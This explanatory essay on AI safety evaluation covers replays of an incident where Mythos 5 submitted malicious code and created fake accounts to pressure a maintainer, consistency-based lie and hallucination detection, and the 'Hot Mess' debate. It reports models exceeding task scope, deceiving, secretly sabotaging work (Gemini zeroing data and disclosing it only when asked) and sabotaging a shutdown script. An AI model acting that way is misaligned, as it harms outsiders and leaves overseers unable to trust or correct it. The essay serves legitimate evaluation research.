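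In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the run from just before the model submitted the code.

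When a run becomes too long for the model to take in at once, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. The researchers added facts to this summary as though Mythos 5 had discovered them earlier. Some of these facts suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and others stated it outright. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, with a simulator inventing the results of its commands.

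When asked after about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every re-run, even after 16 edits. The researchers then added a section to the summary explicitly telling it not to attack, and it still did so in 3 of 25 re-runs. With so few re-runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

Those three cases are alarming, but the other 22 show that the instruction had a large effect. A developer would also normally put such an instruction in the prompt. Here it was in a summary, next to a description of an attack already under way, and the model noticed the contradiction. This agrees fairly well with Anthropic's result, in which facts about the target had little effect and a direct statement had a large one. However, a single line about a live host stopped Mythos 5's original plan in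 Anthropic's replay, while 16 edits, some equally direct, did not stop it in the institute's. This might be because the edits were in different places or because the attacks were at different stages.

The institute replayed the same situation with other models. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 also often continued the attack. Opus 5.5 never did, but it was more likely to suspect it was in an alignment test. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

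### Starting from the beginning

A replay begins with the model already in a problematic situation, so it can't show how often the model gets into one. To estimate that, both organisations built simulated cybersecurity tests resembling the incidents and ran models through them from the start.

| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (UK AISI) |
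|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 clearly does worst in both tests, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 do better. But Anthropic's rate for Mythos 5.1 is about a hundred times the institute's. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because Anthropic counted any severely harmful action, including faking an identity, which the institute treated as an earlier stage of an attack. The scenarios also differed, and in Anthropic's tests another model played the environment and tried to bring out misbehaviour. With 150 runs, the standard error of a 33% rate is about 4 percentage points, so sampling noise accounts for very little of the disagreement.

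Neither set of rates predicts how often these models attack outsiders in ordinary use. Anthropic's scenario had no solution within the permitted scope, and the company doesn't know how often such situations arise. Even in the institute's original challenge, which had a real internet connection, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in only 21% of runs.

### What a replay can't settle

Researchers usually replay only the runs that went wrong. All 80 starting runs in the *Thought Branches* blackmail study ended in blackmail, and the companies and institutes investigate transcripts because something alarming happened in them. If 1% of runs reach the point where the coding agent suspects an outdated test, and 35% of re-runs from there end in a deletion, only 0.35% of all runs end in a deletion by that route. An evaluator who studies only the failures may also mistake a common thought for a cause.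 The agent might suspect outdated tests just as often in runs where it doesn't delete them, and re-running some of those runs from the same point would reveal this.

Re-running one transcript a thousand times gives a precise rate for that transcript, but the rate may not apply to others. The choice of transcript can reverse a comparison between models. When Anthropic gave Opus 5 the record of the Mythos 5 incident and sampled its next turn, it declined to proceed every time, but it almost always proceeded when given the internal model's record. In both cases, Opus 5 was continuing another model's text, so the results may not reflect what it would do after its own earlier actions.

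Misbehaviour earlier in the text may also encourage more of it. Anthropic accepts that its models may have misbehaved in re-runs partly because they were continuing a pattern. Evaluators sometimes want to measure this tendency. UK AISI, for example, has a standing test that starts a model partway through an attempt to sabotage safety research to see whether it continues the sabotage.

An evaluator can restore the text of a run, but not the state of the websites and people the model dealt with. The package on PyPI is gone, and the maintainer knows about the attack. Evaluators wouldn't repeat the attack on real people anyway, so another model has to simulate the responses of websites, security systems and people. If the simulated website is easier to break into than the real one, more attacks will succeed in the re-runs than would in reality. If it behaves oddly, the model being tested may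 become suspicious.

Edits have a similar problem, because any insertion can affect the outcome. When Anthropic began the internal model's reasoning with a neutral sentence, the rate at which it backed off rose from 5.5% to 14%. A sentence asserting that the target was real raised the rate to 100%, so its content clearly mattered, but an edit that raised it to 15% would not have shown that its content mattered. An edit should therefore be compared with a neutral edit of the same kind, not with the untouched text.

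The hardest problem is specific to incidents like these. The researchers wanted to know whether Mythos 5 was wrong to treat a real environment as simulated, but they ran their replays in simulated environments. In every severely harmful run of Anthropic's test, the model had correctly written that the whole environment or the people in it were fake. Such a model might act more cautiously where the harm would be real, so the test may overstate the danger. The institute left GPT-6 Astra out of its replays for this reason. In 89% of the institute's test runs from the start, Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated.

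Evaluation awareness can instead make a model look better behaved than it is. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of the institute's runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 is real.

Re-runs also can't show how training produced the behaviour. Anthropic found no single cause in the training of Mythos 5, but it thinks that leaving out exercises that reward accepting failure when a task is impossible probably contributed. It had trained one version of the model with these exercises and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was "within the run-to-run variance we had seen in the past", a phrase that could refer to repeated tests or repeated training. Employees found this version more usable, and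 Anthropic released it as Mythos 5. The company now believes that leaving the exercises out was a mistake.

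## What do inconsistent answers say about a model's values and honesty?

When a model contradicts itself from one run to the next, at least one of its answers must be wrong. Researchers first used this fact to improve answers. In self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022, a model works through the same problem many times and the most common final answer is selected. If a model has a 60% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right on each run, the majority of 11 runs will be right about 75% of the time. If the chance is 40%, that falls to about 25%, because voting favours the more common answer whether or not it is true.

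### Disagreement as a warning sign

The votes can also show when to distrust an answer, since a model that gives five different answers in ten runs is probably guessing. In 2023, Potsawee Manakul and colleagues built SelfCheckGPT, a detector based on this idea that samples several outputs and looks for sentences that the other samples contradict. As *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the intuition is that a model is more consistent about things it knows.

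A word-for-word comparison would exaggerate the disagreement, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. To avoid this, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured how much the meaning of the answers varies. They sample ten answers and put two in the same group if each implies the other. If a share $p_c$ of the answers falls in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

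$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

If all ten answers mean the same thing, there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0. If they split 5–3–2, it is

$$-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 0.35+0.36+0.32 = 1.03$$

Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. This version needs only the answers, so an outside tester can use it on a commercial model. Another version also uses the token probabilities.

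Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Entropy calculated from the exact wording scored 0.69. Some of the remaining mistakes came from how the method grouped answers by meaning. When a model was asked for the launch date of a television service, it sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The method counted these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

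Later work has refined the approach. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) offers a more efficient way to estimate semantic entropy. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) addresses the problem that models trained to follow instructions may give nearly the same answer every time even when they are uncertain, which makes their entropy misleadingly low.

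### Errors that never vary

Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect confabulations, which they define as claims that are wrong and arbitrary, in that a different sampling seed might have produced a different claim. They explicitly exclude misconceptions learned from training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and lies told in pursuit of a reward. These exclusions leave out the most important cases for detecting misalignment. A model that hides a wrong goal behind the same false statement in every run has a semantic entropy of 0, and so does a model that reliably tells the truth. As *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) notes, the measure depends only on the model's own output distribution, so it can't distinguish between two models whose answers are equally uniform.

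Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well semantic entropy detects consistent and varying errors on factual questions. They called an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 were all wrong answers with the same meaning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, depending on the model and the question set, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors.

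This drop follows partly from how the errors were chosen, because an error selected for its lack of variation can hardly have a higher entropy than a correct answer. But scores also dropped for probes, which are small classifiers that Tan and colleagues trained on a model's internal activity. When they tested the probes on a different set of questions from the one used in training, the scores fell from 0.86–0.92 on varying errors to 0.69–0.79 on self-consistent ones.

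Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs than smaller models did, but they gave the same wrong answer every time about as often, or slightly more often. So consistency checks may catch a shrinking share of the remaining mistakes as models improve.

A second model can help detect self-consistent errors, because different models often make different ones. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Adding a probe on a second model raised the AUROC on unfamiliar questions by 0.05 to 0.10.

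Some models that hide the truth do so inconsistently. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied two Qwen3 models whose training led them to censor politically sensitive topics. The models often stated falsehoods about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally told the truth. The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 90 questions and checked them against facts from an uncensored model.

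A majority vote would often select the falsehood here, and semantic entropy might not help much. If a model tells the truth in one run out of ten and repeats the same falsehood in the other nine, its entropy is only 0.33, far below that of the 5–3–2 split. An evaluator who suspects concealment should read the rare answers instead of discarding them, although without outside information it may be unclear whether a rare answer is a truth the model usually conceals or an ordinary mistake. The study also can't show how often censored models reveal the truth, because Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions with mixed answers.

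### Models trained to deceive

Smith and Chughtai (2025) report a common argument that a capable scheming model would be extremely hard to tell from an honest one by its behaviour. Nobody seems to have published error rates for repeated-run checks on models trained to deceive, but tests of other lie detectors suggest that such models are much harder to catch than models instructed to lie.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to deny a hidden behaviour when asked about it. For example, one group invented academic citations, and another did badly at mathematics when the questions were in English. Each model discussed the behaviour openly in its chain of thought, which was evidence that its denials were lies rather than sincere mistakes.

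The researchers tested four lie detectors and scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing gives 0.5. Three detectors used the model's internal activity or its token probabilities. Their median scores were 0.81 to 0.85 when the untrained versions of these models lied on instruction, but they scored 0.65, 0.52 and 0.50 on the models trained to deceive. The fourth, a judge that read the chain of thought, scored 0.82 on the trained models, but the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their deception.

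By contrast, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) report in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* that Qwen3-235B detected lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when simple prompts asked it whether a transcript contained a lie. But the lies in those transcripts came from pressure or cues in the prompt, not from training to conceal something.

A detector's result can also depend heavily on the earlier conversation. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes performed worst on a model trained to underperform at mathematics. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest answers, they caught only 5% of its lies. Adding an example of the model's underperformance earlier in the conversation raised the probes' AUROC from 0.63 to 0.93.

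Follow-up questions might expose some lies that repeating the same question would not. *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025) tested this kind of questioning on models instructed to deceive. When the models lied again on a follow-up question, the second lie was consistent with the first in 75% of cases for o1 and about 87% for GPT-4o.

### Does a model have stable values?

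An evaluator can check a factual answer against the facts but can't check a stated preference that way, so consistency is one of the few available signs that the preference means anything. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found a good deal of consistency. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1 and swapped the order of the two options.

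From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number for how much the model values it. Their formula treats a utility as a random quantity with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and gives the chance that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ as

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ turns the gap between the means into a probability. The model chooses each option half the time when the means are equal, and chooses $x$ 84% of the time when the mean for $x$ is higher by an amount equal to the square root in the denominator.

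The formula fitted larger models better. Their preferences also contained fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle. Some of the values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers note that it may deny such a preference if asked directly.

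*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found much less stability. The researchers gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of words. Changing the format often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sampling noise probably explains little of this, since the researchers used temperature 0 and averaged three runs.

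Earlier results fall between the two. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) tested models on 8,000 questions and found them relatively consistent across paraphrases, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions. They were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving.

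The findings conflict less than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues also varied the wording, language and option labels, and GPT-4o's overall ranking of outcomes stayed much the same. A ranking of 500 outcomes, from trivial to momentous, can stay much the same even if many closely ranked pairs swap places. An opinion survey probably contains more questions where the choice is close, so a small formatting effect can change the answer.

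Khan and colleagues also report a case study in which the main findings of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when a model could say it was indifferent between the options. A forced choice always records a preference, even if the model has none.

### What averaging can hide

Averaging over many runs can produce a coherent ranking from answers that are close to random. Suppose a model chooses X over Y in 55% of runs, Y over Z in 55%, and X over Z in 60%. If an evaluator asks about each pair once, the three answers form a cycle 24% of the time, compared with 25% for coin flips. But if the evaluator asks about each pair a thousand times and takes the majority answer, the ranking will almost always be X, then Y, then Z.

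A utility model fitted to these answers would correctly predict every majority choice, but only about 57% of the individual answers. Mazeika and colleagues convert each measured probability into a simple preference for one option before comparing it with the utilities, so the accuracy they report is for majority choices.

However, weak leanings probably don't explain their results for the largest models. They seem to have computed the chance of a cycle directly from the choice probabilities. Leanings as weak as those in the example would have kept that chance near 24%, but it was below 1%, so most of the models' choices must have been fairly decisive.

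Averaging over the order of the options hides a different kind of instability. These two models would get the same score:

| | Chooses X when it comes first | Chooses X when it comes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak preference for X | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Strong habit of choosing the first option | 100% | 20% | 60% |

Mazeika and colleagues found that even leading models sometimes chose "A" whichever outcome it stood for. They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, and some good evidence supports this. GPT-4o chose "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car, but it always took the money at $10,000 and always took the car at $1,000. Treating "always A" as an even split also made the fitted utilities predict choices left out of the fitting more accurately.

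Under this interpretation, safety evaluators still have a problem, because users don't average the model's answers over both orders. If the model decides a close case by position, a user who asks once gets whichever option came first.

To distinguish a stable value from a product of averaging, an evaluator could estimate the utilities from one set of wordings and orders, then use them to predict individual answers under other wordings and orders. The new questions should include a "no preference" option and tasks that require the model to act on its choice. If the value is stable, the predictions should be nearly as accurate as for repeats of the original questions. Mazeika and colleagues tried something similar with open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility just over 60% of the time, so the utilities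 clearly had some predictive power but were often wrong.

Asking a second model may help less with values than with facts. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utilities, so two models might well share an undesirable preference.

### Inconsistency that follows a condition

A model's answers can vary at random or in response to the situation, such as pressure from a user or the presence of an observer. Random variation suggests that the model has no settled answer. If the answer changes with the audience, the model may be adjusting what it says for a purpose.

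Some tests of honesty first ask a question neutrally, to find out what the model believes, and then ask it again when the model has a reason to say something else. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures honesty separately from accuracy, found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

If a model is asked a question only once without pressure and once with it, random variation can look like dishonesty. Suppose the model answers correctly 70% of the time in both conditions. It will seem to lie in 21% of pairs ($0.7 \times 0.3$), by answering correctly without pressure and incorrectly with it.

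| | Right when neutral | Right under pressure | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure has no effect | 70% | 70% | 21% | 21% |
| Pressure has a large effect | 90% | 40% | 54% | 4% |

In the first case, the two kinds of change are equally common, so they cancel out. An evaluator who counts changes in both directions, or who repeats the question several times in each condition, will see that pressure made no difference.

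Hopkins and colleagues at first labelled an answer as sycophantic if it moved towards the user's opinion after a hint. But a hint sometimes changed answers at random in both directions, so they had counted random changes towards the user's opinion as sycophancy. When they had GPT-5 review the labels for all types of lie, about 25% of the labels changed.

Even a difference that persists across repeated runs may not be a lie. One of their prompts cast the model as a company spokesperson, and in that role it gave a misleading reason for a product recall. The model may have been playing a character, or the role may have changed what it treated as true. In either case, a detector trained on such examples might learn to recognise a change of role rather than dishonesty.

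Comparing a model's answers across different tasks can also expose a falsehood that it repeats on every run. Cooney and colleagues trained one model to believe that its user was female and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked directly, it said it had no such information. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb. Each prompt could give the same result in a hundred runs, so finding the contradiction requires comparing the two.

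### What Mythos 5 said in private

Anthropic looked for this kind of dependence after Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI during a security test. The researchers cut the record of the run at many points, inserted a question from a person, and sampled the model's reply. In 13% of its answers, Mythos 5 admitted that its actions might cause real harm. The figure rose to 27% when the researchers described the reply as a private note that operators would not read.

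Whether the harm is real doesn't depend on whether an operator reads the answer, so a model reporting its beliefs honestly should have given the same answer in both cases. But Anthropic doesn't consider the effect large, and an invitation to write a private note may encourage any model to voice more doubts. A better test would compare the private note with an equally unusual note that operators would read. The result also doesn't show that the private answers were the honest ones.

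Answers drawn at the same point in the run tended to agree, so extra answers at each point would have added little precision, as with repeated runs of one test prompt.

The model's answers depended much more on the stage of the run than on privacy. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged a possible real-world impact in about 88% of answers. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and close to zero by the time it published the package, around action 1,400. Later, after the software had replaced part of the record with a summary, the figure rose to about 40%. An evaluator who interviewed the model only once could have concluded either that it understood the risk or that it was sure there was none, depending on when the interview took place. The wording of the question also mattered, since "What's going on?" often got a different answer from "Are you connected to the real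 internet?"

When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It stopped or scaled down its plans in only 7% of cases. In 56%, it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

Anthropic argues that when two answers contradict each other like this, at least one can't be an honest report of what the model believes. The researchers' question contained no new evidence about the target, so it gave the model no good reason to become more certain, though the model might have changed its mind anyway.

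## Does erratic misbehaviour rule out a wrong goal?

A model that keeps contradicting itself may have no settled aim, in which case its misbehaviour would be a series of accidents. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suggested that this could become more common as AI improves, based on a "hot mess" theory that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. Humans, for example, are apparently the smartest animals, yet they undermine their own plans and change their objectives over time. Most work on the risks of very advanced AI instead assumes that a smart AI would pursue one goal consistently.

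Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), working through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, tried to measure this in language models in *The Hot Mess of AI*. If the paper's conclusion is right, evaluators should expect fewer hidden goals and more random breakdowns, and design their tests accordingly.

### Splitting an error in two

The method divides a model's error into bias and variance. Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. For a multiple-choice question, let $y$ be a list of numbers with a 1 for the right option and a 0 for each of the others. Let $f$ be the same kind of list for the model's answer in one run, and $\bar f$ the average of $f$ over many runs. Then

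$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-f\|^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\|y-\bar f\|^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar f-f\|^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. For a set of questions, it is the total variance divided by the total error:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

These three models all get a question wrong at least 60% of the time. The right answer is A.

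| Model's answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A 40%, C 60% | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| A 40%, B, C and D 20% each | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |

The second and third models are wrong equally often, but the third model's wrong answers are more scattered, so more of its error counts as variance. The paper's main results for multiple-choice questions use the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of squared distance, but squared distance gives similar patterns.

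Hägele and colleagues estimated variance by running each model repeatedly without retraining it, at least 30 times per question in most tests. Statisticians usually retrain the model with different seeds instead. On the science and general-knowledge questions, the 30 runs used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three runs for each, so the variance there reflects changes in the prompt as well as sampling.

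### Longer reasoning, larger models

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all from 2025. They answered graduate-level science questions, fixed real software bugs, and answered safety questions, such as whether they would accept a change to their objectives. For the coding tasks, the researchers recorded which automated tests the model's code passed in each run.

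Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning, or with the number of actions in the coding tasks. Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers also compared runs of the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate. The evidence from the multiple-choice safety questions is weaker, because the paper leaves out question sets that showed no noticeable trend.

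Other work also finds that agents go wrong by chance. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examined 11 model families and found that capable agents could drift away from the sequence of tool calls that usually works. Agents that failed a task every time tended to repeat the same wrong sequence, while those that sometimes succeeded varied the most between runs.

Model size had a less consistent effect. On general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors, and their error-incoherence fell on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, but this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained tiny models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that the models learned the right objective before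 they could pursue it reliably over many steps.

With $E$ answers averaged together, the variance fell in proportion to $1/E$ and the bias stayed the same, as theory predicts. For the third model in the table, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 0.72 to 0.072 and leave bias² at 0.48, so error-incoherence would drop from 60% to 13%.

### Accidents or schemes

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their example, from a blog post about the paper, is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

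The researchers make an exception for goals that developers train into a model by mistake. Part of the bias is the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the rest is the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. Greater capability should reduce the first gap, along with the variance, but it won't reduce the second. If training rewards a coding agent for passing tests by any means, a more capable agent may delete failing tests more reliably. The researchers believe that their tasks had no serious problem of this kind. They recommend relatively more research on badly specified objectives and on reward hacking, which is when a model gets a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

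### A dispute over one word

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (February 2026), RobertM objects that the paper switches between a technical and an ordinary meaning of "incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is confused or works against itself, but the technical term means only that variance makes up a large share of the error, however small that error is. RobertM imagines a very capable model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence would be over 99.9%, but this would be no reason to think it couldn't pursue a harmful goal. Under the same definition, a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

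RobertM also disputes the evidence on model size. For example, the errors of the Gemma 3 models became more consistent with size on four of five groups of questions. The bias of the tiny models came from a lack of ability rather than misalignment. RobertM concludes that the experiments don't support forecasts about superintelligent AI, and that the paper more or less assumes that models won't deceive their developers.

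The researchers accepted part of this criticism. One of them replied that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and also agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. *The Hot Mess of AI* defines "incoherence" in its ICLR conference abstract, but the revised version uses "error-incoherence".

Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post, parts of which he called sloppy, but defended the paper. He pointed out that error-incoherence rose with intelligence in two of three settings. However, neither setting tested a full-sized language model on a task. One was the tiny-model experiment, and the other was a survey in which one group of people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. The finding about longer reasoning, which he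 called extremely robust, has much better support.

He also rejected the charge about deceptive models, writing that a "deceptive schemer maps cleanly onto bias-dominated failures" because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers didn't want. If a model's errors are mostly variance, any unintended goal it pursues should differ between copies and over time, which he considers a much better situation.

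One commenter on the LessWrong forum argued for this view more fully. A highly capable model with a settled goal should usually find the best way to pursue it and so do much the same thing each time. Varied failures are therefore some evidence against such a goal. Another commenter answered that the best strategy is often random. A poker player who bluffs in every hand, or in none, is easy to beat. A model trying to avoid detection could likewise have good reason to misbehave only occasionally.

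### Other explanations for the variation

A separate critique is that longer reasoning does go with more variable errors, but that this may not reveal anything about the models. For many questions, a short argument may support only one or two of the options, while a longer one can make several seem plausible. Anyone who reasoned at length would then give more varied answers. Comparing long and short runs on the same question doesn't remove this effect. This explanation would also fit the finding that Qwen3 models of very different sizes had nearly the same relationship between length and error-incoherence on the science questions, although the relationship differed between model families. Hägele and colleagues say they didn't investigate the mechanism.

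Part of the result may also come from how error-incoherence is calculated. Suppose bias², the steady part of the error, is 0.01 on both short and long tasks, but ordinary slips raise the variance from 0.01 on short tasks to 0.09 on long ones. Error-incoherence would rise from 50% to 90%, but the rise would give no additional reason to believe that the model lacks a wrong goal.

A third critic argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, fail to check for a danger it could have discovered with one more command, or understand the situation fully and still choose the harmful action. The critic suggests telling these apart by re-running the failed cases with changes. If repeating the forgotten instruction just before the decision fixes the behaviour, the model had lost track of it. If giving the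 model a way to ask for more information fixes the behaviour, the model had failed to check. Only failures that persist after both changes would point to the model's values.

The critic expects that forgetting explains most of the variation but reports no experiment. Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 break-in give this idea some support, because the user's message limiting the scope of the task had less effect the further back it was.

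Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, add that even a coherent model might vary its answers because the question is ambiguous or because it has no preference between the options. They give the example of reasoning models that sabotaged a script meant to shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. The resistance largely disappeared in later tests where the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task. The models had probably interpreted an unclear instruction differently in different runs.

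### Planned sabotage that looks like noise

An invented example shows how little error-incoherence can reveal about intent. Suppose a coding agent sabotages a task in a share $q$ of runs. Score each run 1 for sabotage and 0 for honest work, so the correct score is always 0. The average score is $q$, which gives

$$\text{bias}^2 = q^2, \qquad \text{variance} = q(1-q), \qquad \text{error} = q^2+q(1-q) = q$$

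and therefore

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{q(1-q)}{q} = 1-q$$

This is the formula that Hägele and colleagues use for coding tasks, reduced to a single pass-or-fail test. If the agent sabotages 1% of runs, the measure is 99%, whether it typed the wrong command by accident or planned each sabotage carefully, hid the evidence and lied about it afterwards. The formula depends only on the failure rate, so for a yes-or-no outcome on one task, error-incoherence gives no information beyond the failure probability.

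Sohl-Dickstein's reply about schemers therefore holds for a model that schemes in nearly every run, but not for one that schemes in a few. Some real cases fall between the two. Anthropic describes a transcript in which Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment, secretly replaced some of its data with zeros, let the run appear successful, and disclosed the change only under direct questioning. In Lynch and colleagues' tests, Gemini committed sabotage in 11 of 20 runs, which gives an error-incoherence of 45%, and Kimi K2.6 did so in only one, which gives 95%. Kimi's higher figure doesn't make its one sabotage more likely to have been an accident.

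The same formula can make a more consistent model look less coherent. If a larger model cuts its failure probability from 50% to 5%, it does the same thing in 95% of runs instead of half, but its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 95%. This may help explain a disagreement about the data. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the *Hot Mess* results and found that larger models were more consistent on most of the usual measures.

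Error-incoherence also depends on where the re-runs start. Mythos 5's 21% rate of unsanctioned action in the UK AI Security Institute's challenge gives an error-incoherence of 79%. But the institute also replayed the worst run from a point where the attack was already under way, and the model always continued unless it was explicitly told to stop. Without that instruction, error-incoherence was 0%. Chance seems to have affected whether the model began an attack much more than whether it carried on with one. In a reply to RobertM, one of the researchers said the paper didn't study this kind of consistency within a single run.

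Variation can also come from an agent consistently following a rule that depends on a condition the evaluator hasn't noticed. Suppose an agent sabotages a task whenever the date in its prompt falls on a Sunday. An evaluator who repeats the task throughout the week and ignores the date will find sabotage in one run out of seven, with an error-incoherence of 86%. If the evaluator groups the runs by day, the error-incoherence falls to 0%, because the agent always sabotages the task on Sundays and never on other days.

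Sohl-Dickstein's point about consistency over time still matters for how much damage a model can do. If a scheme requires the model to misbehave in ten sessions, each with an independent 1% chance, it will succeed on average once in $10^{20}$ attempts. Rare misbehaviour is therefore much less dangerous when it has to continue across many sessions. But a single run may be enough to leak a password or add a hidden weakness to a program, and a widely used model would get many chances to do so.

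### Comparing the failures with one another

An evaluator can compare occasional failures to see whether they share a purpose. If an agent fails in 20 of 2,000 runs, and in all 20 it weakens the same monitoring system and conceals the change, the failures probably have a common cause. If it deletes a file in one run, misreads a date in another and gets stuck in a loop in a third, accident is a better explanation.

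Graham and colleagues developed a method that could help with this, although they applied it to all of a model's answers and not just the failures. They asked each model each of 175 clear questions 20 times. The questions had either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer, so ambiguity and indifference were unlikely to explain contradictions. A judge sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at the same time. Commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question.

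Models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned were much less consistent. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code, which is known to cause misaligned answers on unrelated subjects, gave five incompatible identities when asked 20 times to describe itself. Another model was trained on harmless-looking facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. It often identified itself as Hitler, but it was equally likely to say the user was Hitler when asked "Who am I?" Graham and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't have a coherent Hitler persona and instead brings up Hitler in almost any context.

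These models gave many misaligned answers but apparently had no single stable character or goal, which fits the account in *Hot Mess*. Some of the inconsistency may come from general damage caused by the training, since the two least consistent models also lost 16 and 20 percentage points on a school mathematics test. Mixing ordinary data into the training restored normal consistency in models with a political slant, but the researchers tried this only a few times.

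The commercial models' good scores don't rule out occasional scheming, because an answer that a model gives 1% of the time would usually not appear in 20 runs of a question.

### What voting hides

Steady and occasional faults require different tests. For the sabotaging agent, this table shows how many runs an evaluator needs for a 95% chance of seeing sabotage at least once, and how often a majority vote over five runs would record sabotage.

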